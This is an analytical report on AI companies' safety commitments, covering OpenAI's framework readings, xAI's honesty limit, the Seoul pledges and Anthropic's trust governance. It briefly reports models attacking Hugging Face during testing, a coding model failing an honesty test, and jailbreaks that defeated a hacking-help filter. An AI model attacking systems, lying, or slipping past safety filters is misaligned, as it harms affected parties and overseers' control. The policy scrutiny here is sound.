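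xAI's 50% limit on lying in the MASK test was much more precise, but a week after adopting it, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company's justification was that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that losing control of a model is arguably a greater danger when it acts as an agent, as coding models do. If xAI had intended an exception for coding models, it could have written one the week before.

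A company can technically keep a promise about deployment while the danger arises elsewhere. The Hugging Face attack exposed this gap at OpenAI. The misalignment safeguards in OpenAI's framework apply to large-scale internal deployment, and a model taking a test is not clearly deployed. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. It also acknowledged that it had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, and had not covered every use of a model with tools.

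OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all tests involving tools and all trial-and-error training for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Because a wider definition is this expensive, a company has a financial reason to prefer a narrow one.

The word "halt" also left room for interpretation. While Astra's rating was uncertain, OpenAI paused only the activities that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. It restarted its largest training run on August 28, four days before confirming the Critical rating. The framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified the necessary safeguards, and the company had been writing and testing new requirements throughout August. Its conduct fits that wording, but a reader could have taken "halt further development" to mean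 that all work on the model would stop.

### Whether a safeguard is good enough

The testing of GPT-5.3-Codex shows how much room for interpretation OpenAI's phrase "sufficiently minimize" leaves. Testers hired by OpenAI spent 1,375 hours attacking the automated filter that blocks help with hacking. They were looking for universal jailbreaks, which work on every prohibited request in a set. They found six, and fourteen others that worked on most of the set. Testers at the UK AI Security Institute developed another universal jailbreak in about ten hours. It succeeded on about 78% of requests, with up to 200 attempts at each.

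OpenAI decided that these results were no reason to delay the release. It argued that jailbreaks would be hard to discover, that it could still detect and ban people who used them, and that it would fix those it learned about. OpenAI may be right, because the filter is only one of several defenses an attacker has to get past. Under the framework, staff should also set an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard. But the public system card doesn't give the number of jailbreaks that would have stopped the release, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI would have accepted many more than the six that testers found.

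OpenAI's leadership can also reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) conclude that the policy's text does not guarantee any practice for reducing risk. OpenAI still built filters, monitoring and identity checks for GPT-5.3-Codex, and it reported their failures in unusual detail.

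### Twenty percent of what?

An exact percentage does not help much if nobody knows what it is a percentage of. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years. Compute is computing power, which AI researchers need for almost any large experiment.

"To date" seems to fix the base at what OpenAI had in July 2023, although "secured" could include chips it had ordered but not received. The announcement included neither the size of the base nor a schedule. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power a year in 2023 and doubled that every year, it would have 1,500 in total over the four years, and the promise could mean very different amounts.

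| Reading | Total for the team | Share of all computing power in the fourth year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 amount, spread over four years | 20 | 0.6% |
| 20% of the 2023 amount, every year | 80 | 2.5% |
| 20% of everything, every year | 300 | 20% |

The promise covers fifteen times as much compute on its largest reading as on its smallest. The largest reading is hard to reconcile with the words "to date", but someone who remembered only "20% of compute" would probably expect it.

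OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year after forming it, when its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for more compute and that the team never came close to getting 20%. If those accounts are right, OpenAI probably fell short under most interpretations of the promise. But ten months into a four-year promise, outsiders could not establish how far behind OpenAI was, because they didn't know the total that the 20% was based on or the schedule for providing it.

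A more recent allegation involves a more clearly worded promise. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI promised in its Frontier Governance Framework to assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in four areas, including loss of control. The Midas Project found no tiers in the safety reports for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law, and that the framework explains how its existing practices fit the legal requirements.

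That reply is strongest for cybersecurity, where OpenAI published a rating under its older framework. It is weaker for loss of control, which that framework did not rate separately. OpenAI could also have assigned the tiers without publishing them, and the argument would then depend on what it had promised to disclose.

### Bad faith and real uncertainty

A company may read its promise favorably in good faith, because tests can stop being informative. Astra scored 100% on a public test of the ability to exploit known flaws, but OpenAI suspected that some of the answers had been in Astra's training data and had to build a replacement from twenty recently disclosed flaws. Authors also cannot foresee every case. Anthropic's 2023 test of whether a model could copy itself included writing a simple worm, a task that by 2026 would reveal little about how dangerous a model was.

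The pattern of a company's decisions is more informative than any single decision. If uncertainty were the only cause, some doubtful calls would go against the company's interests, and some have. OpenAI accepted the High rating for GPT-5.3-Codex without proof, and announced that Astra might be Critical the day after reaching that conclusion. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards on similar grounds. Although these decisions went against the companies' interests, none held up a release for long. Companies read their commitments leniently when a strict reading would have required something they did not have ready, such as adequate monitoring of internal use at OpenAI, or a coding model that met the honesty limit at xAI.

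A company also deserves more trust if it publishes an interpretation before it knows which model will benefit than if it discovers an ambiguity the week it launches a model. By this standard, the OpenAI and xAI interpretations look worse than Anthropic's survey, which Anthropic used because its tests had stopped working.

### Tests, judges and published reasons

Choosing tests in advance worked for one part of the GPT-5.3-Codex decision. OpenAI had set thresholds for hacking ability, the model passed them, and the company acted on the result. The dispute arose over long-range autonomy, for which OpenAI had no comparable test. xAI used a public test with an exact limit, but could still decide which models the limit covered. Anthropic had tests, but its model became too capable for them to be informative. A company that relies on fixed tests therefore has to say in advance which models they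 apply to and what it will do when they stop being informative. The safest default is the burden of proof Anthropic accepted in 2024, though this would sometimes impose expensive safeguards on a harmless model.

An outside judge could have settled the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute quickly, since the main question was how to read two tables in a public document. Judging whether Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher would have taken weeks of access to the model and the people using it. OpenAI has begun to allow this kind of access. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. The pilot includes procedures for resolving disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest. But evaluating safeguards is different from ruling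 on what the framework requires, and a ruling would bind OpenAI only if the company could not release a model that violated it. Gallagher adds that auditors are of little use if the company sets an easy standard, and notes that in financial accounting a separate body writes the rules.

Publishing the reasons for a decision is the easiest of these remedies, and most of the evidence in this dispute comes from published reasoning. Critics could challenge OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex because the company had disclosed its interpretation, its lack of good tests and the limits of its monitoring. They had much less to work with when it gave no reasons for its rating of the models that attacked Hugging Face. Companies therefore have an incentive to stay silent, which a duty to publish reasons for every threshold decision would reduce. A company could also agree that a new reading which loosens a rule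 will apply only to later models, to prevent interpretations made for a particular launch. OpenAI could then still have clarified its sentence in February, but GPT-5.3-Codex would have had to meet the stricter version.

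## Were the Seoul commitments of 2024 kept?

In addition to writing their own scaling policies, many companies jointly promised in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks before the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. By March 2025, twelve of the eventual twenty signatories had done so, one of them only in draft. The companies also promised to hold back any model whose risks they could not control. That promise is much harder to check, and several of the leading companies have since loosened the matching terms in their own policies.

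### What the companies signed

The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the sixteen companies that signed at the AI Seoul Summit on May 21: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Inflection AI, Cohere, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Naver, G42, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA joined later. The government added names to its list on February 7, 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, and MLex (2025) reported that the number of Chinese companies had risen significantly.

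The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs. Each signatory agrees to assess a model's risks before deploying it, set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and explain how its safeguards will keep risks below them. It also agrees to assign responsibility for this work within the company and to be open with the public about its progress. The strongest promise, in paragraph IV, is "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep the risks below the thresholds.

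*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* calls this a strong pre-commitment that puts preventing emergencies ahead of commercial pressure. On paper it is stronger than several of the companies' own policies, because it covers development as well as release and has no competitor clause. But much of the text leaves the judgment to the company:

- **The thresholds.** Each company sets its own. It should take advice from its home government "as appropriate", a phrase that occurs four times in the text.
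- **The verdict on a model.** Companies may continue only "if they assess" that the remaining risks would stay below the thresholds, so a company that makes a favorable assessment has kept its word.
- **The models covered.** The commitments apply only to "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A company with weaker models can argue that it owes nothing.
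- **What the public learns.** A company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit for society.

The text also has a revision clause, under which the signatories' "approaches" may evolve if the companies publish their reasons. The clause describes these approaches as detailed in paragraphs I to VIII, and the promise not to develop or deploy is in paragraph IV, so a company could read the clause as permission to change even that promise. On this reading, Anthropic complied in February 2026, when it dropped its unilateral pause and explained why at length. On a stricter reading, only the methods may evolve, and Anthropic's current policy is hard to reconcile with what it signed in Seoul.

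Nobody has the authority to choose between these readings, because the signatories and the two host governments gave no body the power to check compliance or punish a breach. On the day of the announcement, Computer Weekly asked the responsible British department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the department replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, 2024). There was already some reason for doubt, because four major developers had agreed at the previous summit to let Britain's AI Safety Institute test their models before release, and three of them had not yet given it that access, according to a Politico report from April 2024. Yoshua Bengio, who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the Seoul commitments in the government's own announcement, but added that other regulatory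 measures would "obviously" have to accompany them.

### Who published a framework

The duty to publish is the easiest part to check. The table groups the twenty signatories by what they had published by December 2025, based mainly on the list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| Record | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Detailed policy before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
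| Policy by March 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Draft by March 2025, adopted policy in August 2025 | xAI |
| A related document only | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Published counts of the companies that failed to deliver a promised framework range from six to eight, depending on whether IBM and Samsung are included. IBM summarized its existing practices for governing AI, and Samsung published a safety framework for the AI that runs on its devices. METR does not count either document as one of the promised frameworks.

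Some of the companies that did not keep their commitments had been enthusiastic at the start. In the British announcement, Inflection's co-founder Reid Hoffman said he looked forward to discussing the company's framework at the summit in France. Zhipu's chief executive, Peng Zhang, called robust safety measures "imperative". He later signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely. His company, now called Z.ai, had not published a framework by June 2026.

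The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine leading developers, seven of which signed the Seoul commitments. As of the index's most recent evidence, five of those seven had published frameworks, and Mistral and Z.ai had not. The other two developers, Alibaba and DeepSeek, never signed and had no framework. Mistral has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which companies supply a framework to the EU's AI Office, so it may have one that the public cannot read. That would not satisfy its Seoul commitment to publish one.

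At the last count of all twenty signatories, in December 2025, twelve (60%) had published frameworks. Six months later, the institute checked two of the other eight, and neither had published one.

### xAI misses its own deadline

Counting xAI among the twelve is generous, because it published only a draft for the Paris summit. In that draft, the company said it would adopt a revised version within three months. It missed that deadline, May 10, 2025, as the Midas Project pointed out at the time. xAI adopted a policy in August, six months after the Seoul deadline and three months after its own.

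In July, between the two versions, xAI released Grok 4, then its most capable model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the nonprofit SaferAI, reports that Grok 4 came without a model card, which normally describes a model's tests and limits, although xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results. The model's hacking ability also exceeded the thresholds in the February draft. xAI left those thresholds out of the final policy it adopted a month later.

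xAI had not yet adopted the draft, so it broke no rule in force when it released Grok 4. But the Seoul commitments were supposed to produce thresholds that a company sets before it knows which models will cross them, and xAI removed its thresholds after a model had crossed one. It also softened other terms. Where it had written in February that it "would" do something, it often wrote "may" in August. It dropped a commitment to have outside teams test its safeguards, and a promise to notify law enforcement immediately became a statement that it may do so. xAI published no reasons for these changes.

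### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's best-known dispute over the commitments was about the timing of a model card. On March 25, 2025, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, without one. A Google executive told TechCrunch that the company considered the release experimental. Google published a short card about three weeks later, when the public was already using the model. Outside experts complained that the card had too little detail to show whether Google had kept its commitments.

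In August, sixty British parliamentarians from several parties signed an open letter, organized by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. They asked the company to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to set dates for publishing its safety evaluations. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through rigorous safety checks, including some by Britain's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute).

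The Seoul text requires a company to assess a model before deploying it and to be transparent about how it carries out its commitments, but it sets no deadline for reporting on a particular model. Google could have finished its tests in March and published the results in April without violating the text. The parliamentarians had a stronger case on the text's purpose, since a report that appears weeks after a release cannot help anyone decide whether to trust the model in the meantime. Labeling a model "experimental" also does not reduce the danger if the same people can use it in the same way.

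The parliamentarians could not compel Google to act, but the commitments gave them a text to cite and made the company answer publicly. In February 2026, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro together with its safety documentation. The protest may have contributed to this timing, though laws requiring such documentation had also begun to take effect by then.

### What the published frameworks contain

A company could meet the deadline by publishing a document that omitted most of what it had promised to include. In December 2025, METR compared the twelve published policies and recorded which of nine common elements each contained. The table shows the elements closest to the Seoul text.

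| Element | Policies with it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | None |
| Protection of model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |

Only six companies had thresholds and both kinds of halting condition: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. So fewer than a third of the twenty signatories had published a policy that fully covered the central promise of paragraph IV, and Anthropic withdrew its unilateral version of that promise two months later. Even six may be too high a count, because METR recorded whether a policy contained an element, not how firmly the company had committed to it. Google DeepMind, for example, had given itself alternatives to pausing.

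SaferAI's researchers did grade firmness, scoring the same twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion could range from 0%, if a company's framework did not mention the subject, to 100% for an exemplary commitment. "We may consider" earned less than "we will". One or two researchers scored each framework, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

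Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most of the companies could have promised much more just by adopting commitments that others had already made.

The Seoul signatories did not promise to meet the nuclear industry's standards, so these scores do not measure whether they kept their commitments. Some individual criteria, however, come close to the text. The signatories agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. Yet every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The signatories also agreed to explain how outsiders take part in assessing their models. All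 twelve companies scored zero on a related but more demanding criterion, a commitment to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

The study has some weaknesses. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%, though the researchers disclosed the connection. The ranking also depends heavily on the choice of criteria. SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, at 21% to 20%, but AI Lab Watch, a project that looks at a wider range of conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%. Most importantly, the researchers assessed documents rather than conduct, so a company that wrote ambitious rules and ignored them would score higher than a careful company that wrote little down. They conclude that the frameworks are more useful to the companies themselves than to outsiders trying to hold them to account.

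### The White House commitments as a comparison

Researchers have looked for evidence that companies kept an older set of pledges. In July 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find flaws, to share information about risks, to protect model weights, to label AI-generated content and to report what their models could and could not do.

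Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for each of the sixteen companies, using only what the company itself had publicly disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple did worst, with four (13%).

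Results varied by commitment, and the companies appear to have done most where they had other reasons to do what they promised. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it would want to advertise anyway. The eight companies that make audio or visual models averaged 84% on labeling AI-generated content, where an industry standard already existed. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but that is impossible if, as it reports, eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five got full marks.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the test for sharing information with the government.

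The low score for security is hard to interpret, because a company may protect its weights well but say little about how, and some signatories hardly develop models at all. The scoring was also difficult. Two researchers first answered all 480 questions separately and agreed on 76% of them, whereas two people guessing at random would agree on about half. They settled the rest by discussion. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the wording of the commitments. It is unclear exactly what a company must do to "advance privacy", for instance. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organizations, although the encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

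The study also cannot show what the pledge changed. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, but the first group included the largest developers, which may have been doing more already. To separate the pledge's effect from existing practice, the researchers would have needed to know what each company was doing before it signed. The researchers recommend that companies publish a report six months after any future pledge, listing what they did to fulfill it and what they changed.

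### The latest AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute made a broader and more recent assessment, collecting evidence on 37 indicators from public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, each weighing the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic received a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba received a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

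The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally", in some cases citing competitors. The reviewers argue that this has undermined safety frameworks across the industry, but the grades hardly reflect it. Anthropic's safety framework received a B−, the best grade of any company, a few months after Anthropic removed its pause commitment. The reviewers were grading the whole document, including its reporting and governance, so the grade is a poor guide to whether a company would pause. The institute separately recommended that Anthropic restore the commitment.

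The institute is also an advocate. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes its chair, Max Tegmark, as saying that AI companies are "sprinting toward a cliff". One indicator records whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another records whether it endorsed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence. The outside reviewers limit the institute's influence over the grades, but these two indicators partly measure whether companies agree and cooperate with campaigners. Some of the evidence also comes from the companies themselves. For example, the entry that Anthropic has put most of its framework into practice is based on Anthropic's own survey answer.

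None of these studies tests the promise not to develop or deploy. METR and SaferAI examined what companies wrote, Wang and colleagues examined what companies disclosed about other promises, and the institute combined many kinds of evidence into a general opinion. A direct test would need a model that had crossed a threshold, safeguards that had failed to contain the risk, and a record of what the company did next. The company decides whether the first two have happened, so it can prevent such a test.

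### Did the pledge succeed as a norm?

Defenders can reasonably reply that the signatories mainly needed to make publishing a detailed policy customary, and that they did. According to METR, just three of the sixteen had detailed policies when they met in Seoul. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) recorded that only four companies anywhere had published one by September 2024. As the deadline approached, more companies followed, and by March 2025 METR counted twelve. Of the thirteen original signatories that had no detailed policy in May 2024, seven had published one, at least in draft, within ten months. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that companies had announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025. It is hard to explain why so many companies finished at the same time unless the deadline had some effect.

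Publishing the frameworks has also been useful. Ben Garfinkel, the director of GovAI, predicted in the British announcement that the commitments would speed up shared standards and help the public judge individual companies. SaferAI could score twelve companies only because they had published frameworks, and critics of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex release could quote the company's framework against it. Lawmakers in California and Europe have built on these frameworks.

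But the norm did not spread further between March and December 2025. None of the eight companies that had missed the deadline, including all three Chinese signatories, was embarrassed into publishing a framework in that time. Signing seems to have mattered less for the Chinese companies than for the American ones, perhaps because Chinese developers answer to a different system of rules, in which voluntary public frameworks play a smaller role.

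Publishing a framework also takes little effort. Several companies met the expectation with vague documents, and a careless company can easily copy one, so a framework is a weak signal in Spence's terms. Since signing, the leading developers have published longer and more detailed frameworks but made their promises to pause more conditional, and the expectation that companies will stop has weakened. Part of the reason may be that researchers, journalists and parliamentarians notice a missing framework at once but have to read closely to find a loosened pause commitment.

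It will be difficult to learn much more about the norm from new frameworks. The EU's obligations for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and California law now requires large developers to publish a framework. If Mistral or another late signatory publishes one, it may be doing so to keep its Seoul promise or to comply with regulation.

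## Can benefit-corporation status and Anthropic's trust enforce the mission?

The Seoul commitments left each company to judge its own compliance. Anthropic has two legal structures that could, in principle, make it answer to someone else. It is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has the right to elect most of the directors.

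Benefit-corporation status and the trust both allow Anthropic to pause AI development, but neither requires it to. The trust could choose directors who would insist on a pause, but it has been slow to fill its seats on the board. Under the terms of Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026, the founders and employees can also overrule the trust if they act together.

### What Delaware law asks of directors

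Anthropic is a Delaware company, and Delaware law gives the directors of any company wide discretion. They may spend money on safety if they can connect it to the stockholders' long-term interests, but they can be challenged in court if they openly put another aim first. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware court struck down a takeover defense that the founders of Craigslist had adopted to protect the site's public-service culture. The judge reasoned that the founders had chosen a for-profit company and had to run it for the benefit of its stockholders.

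The directors of a PBC have more freedom. Section 365 of Delaware's corporation law requires them to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator before the company sold shares, gives this benefit as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term good.

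The statute does not specify how much weight each interest should get. Anthropic's stated benefit includes both developing AI and doing so responsibly, so a board could decide that the mission requires the company to keep up with less careful rivals. Anthropic used much the same argument when it dropped its pause commitment. The law would also allow a board to decide that the mission requires the company to stop development, even at great cost to investors.

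Anthropic has never said that its status as a public benefit corporation (PBC) was enough to enforce its mission. Its *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that PBC status makes it "legally permissible" for directors to weigh the public interest against stockholder value, but does not make them directly accountable to the public or give them a reason to care about the public interest.

### Who can sue, and would they win?

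Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and Delaware requires those who sue to together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed, the minimum is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

This makes a large difference at Anthropic. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 846.8 million shares amount to about 5% of the company, which implies a total of about 16.9 billion. Two percent would be about 339 million shares, worth $28 billion at the offering price of $83. Now that the company has listed, about 24,100 shares are enough. Many long-serving employees probably own that many, and charities might too, since each of the seven co-founders has pledged to give away 80% of their stake.

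A case is much harder to win than to bring, because under section 365 directors have done their duty if their decision was informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning company stock is not by itself a conflict of interest.

If the board reads a Risk Report that describes serious dangers, decides that the benefits are greater, and lets the company release the model, an employee who owns enough stock could sue. The directors would probably win by showing that they read the report and that some sensible people agreed with them. The same defense would probably succeed if the board instead paused for six months, the share price halved, and an investor sued.

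The law therefore gives a company that wants to pause protection that Craigslist's founders lacked, but it gives outsiders almost no means of forcing a pause. Section 365 also states that directors owe no duty to members of the public on account of their interest in the mission, so the people whom a dangerous model might harm cannot sue under it. Even a stockholder who sued successfully would rarely recover money from the directors personally, because a disinterested director who gets the balance wrong has not, by default, acted in bad faith.

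The law also does not make it easy to tell whether the company is pursuing its mission. Every two years, a PBC must send its stockholders a statement of how it has promoted its public benefit. It does not have to publish the statement or have anyone outside the company check it, unless its charter or bylaws require it. Anthropic's Risk Reports, which it publishes voluntarily under its scaling policy, contain far more than this law requires.

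A company can also stop being a PBC. Until 2020, this required the votes of two-thirds of the shares. Since then, as with other charter changes, the board must propose it and a majority of the voting power must approve it, unless the charter requires more. Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of general votes and could supply that majority alone, but they would still need the board. The trust has the right to elect most of the board, so protecting Anthropic's legal purpose depends largely on the trust.

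### How the trust works

Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who helped design the trust, explained in their 2023 article *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that Anthropic created a special class of shares, Class T, and gave it to the trust. These shares had almost no financial value, but they let the trust elect some of the company's directors.

At first, the trust could elect one of Anthropic's five directors. That number was set to rise to two and then three, a majority, as time passed or as Anthropic raised certain amounts of money. The board has since grown to seven seats, and the trust has the right to fill four of them.

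The trust has five voting trustees. Anthropic chose the original trustees, and trustees have since elected their own successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Each trustee serves a one-year term so that the others can regularly reconsider the appointment. Electing their own successors makes the trustees more independent of Anthropic than if the company appointed them, but the short terms make it easy for colleagues to drop a trustee who causes trouble.

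Trustees can request any information or resources they reasonably need, but Anthropic can refuse in some cases, for instance to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid effort far out of proportion to its usefulness. The trust also receives advance notice of certain important decisions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong based on the charter Anthropic adopted in September 2026, gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring a majority of the company's shares.

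Most trusts have beneficiaries who can sue if the trustees neglect them. The LTBT is a "purpose trust", which exists to pursue an aim rather than to benefit particular people. Morley and colleagues explain that the company can enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of stockholders who have owned enough stock for long enough. No one else could sue the trustees if they neglected humanity's interests.

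The trust's purpose also mirrors the company's own, rather than putting safety above everything else. The trustees must ensure that Anthropic combines profit with its mission and the interests of the people it affects. A trustee who accepted a risky release to keep the company competitive would not clearly violate that duty.

### Empty seats

Anthropic's trust can have the right to elect a majority of the board without having elected one. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an entry that AI models check against its sources, dates the last step in phasing in that right to November 2024. From then on, the trust could have elected most of the board.

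The trust did not use the right for well over a year. In October 2026, loops counted three directors whom the trust had not chosen: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, an investors' representative. The trust's directors were Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell and Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan. The trust had appointed Narasimhan only that April, and its fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

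If this list is right, the trust had at most three directors on the board, alongside three others, until April 2026. It then had a working majority for less than seven weeks, from Narasimhan's appointment until Kreps's resignation. It had not replaced Kreps as of early October.

Under the charter that loops read, the chief executive breaks a tie on the board if he is a director and has no conflict of interest. With one of the trust's seats empty, its three directors could vote together and still lose, because Dario Amodei could break the tie against them. The trust is responsible for filling the seat, and it has no majority until it does.

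Turnover among the trustees has also been high. In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, had joined the trust. By late October, he was no longer among the four trustees Lichtenberg listed: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was vacant. Bernanke had joined in June and Stubbs in October, so half of the trustees had served less than five months.

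None of the four trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety, although Anthropic lists it first among the subjects in which trustees are meant to have expertise. They are distinguished in other fields, and Bernanke knows better than almost anyone how an independent body withstands pressure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. This matters because the trustees would have to judge for themselves whether Anthropic's account of a model's dangers was right. They can ask for expert help, but would do so only if they suspected they needed it.

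### Could the trustees stop a release?

Accounts of the trust's power over particular decisions seem to conflict. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, says the trust can block important company decisions. According to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), however, Anthropic stated in its S-1 that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management.

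Both descriptions are partly right. The trustees have no general power to stop a model launch, but they influence the people who can. Under the scaling policy, they can request outside reviews of Risk Reports and must approve some of them, but Anthropic only has to consult them on changes to the policy.

Suppose the trustees learn of a model they consider too dangerous, but the chief executive wants to release it. They can advise against the release, but the company can ignore that advice without penalty. They can then ask their directors to take the matter to the board. If all four of the trust's seats are filled and those directors agree, they can outvote the other three, order a delay and, if necessary, replace the chief executive.

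The plan fails if even one of the four directors disagrees. The trustees can remove that director, but the board would then split three to three, and the chief executive would break the tie under the September charter. Removal helps only if the trustees have a replacement ready. They left Kreps's seat empty for more than four months, while a release decision may take only days. The trustees' main power is therefore to choose, well before any dispute, directors who would be willing to stop the company.

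It is also unclear whether such a dispute would reach the directors. Interviewed for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier said he had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus for management to defer to the board on releasing a powerful model. A board can always intervene, but directors who do not have to approve a release may hear about it too late. The board does have a safety and risk committee, which in October consisted of two directors from the trust's side, Narasimhan and Liddell.

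### The November 2026 listing

Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 on November 18, 2026, and they began trading on Nasdaq the next day. By the time the offering closed on November 20, the company had sold 1.127 billion shares, worth about $93.5 billion at that price. A small number of these had belonged to existing stockholders.

Investors in a listed company can normally vote out its directors. To avoid this, Anthropic's founders asked existing shareholders to approve a special class of shares for them, as The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported in September. The table shows the share classes set out in the S-1.

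| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
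| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Through a single Class F share, the founders decide almost everything that stockholders vote on, including who fills the three board seats that do not belong to the trust. The share's voting power does not depend on how much of the company the founders own, and issuing more stock cannot dilute it. Together they have about 1.7 billion Class A shares, roughly a tenth of the total, and Lichtenberg calculates that each could give away 98% of their holding and still have a say in how the Class F vote is cast.

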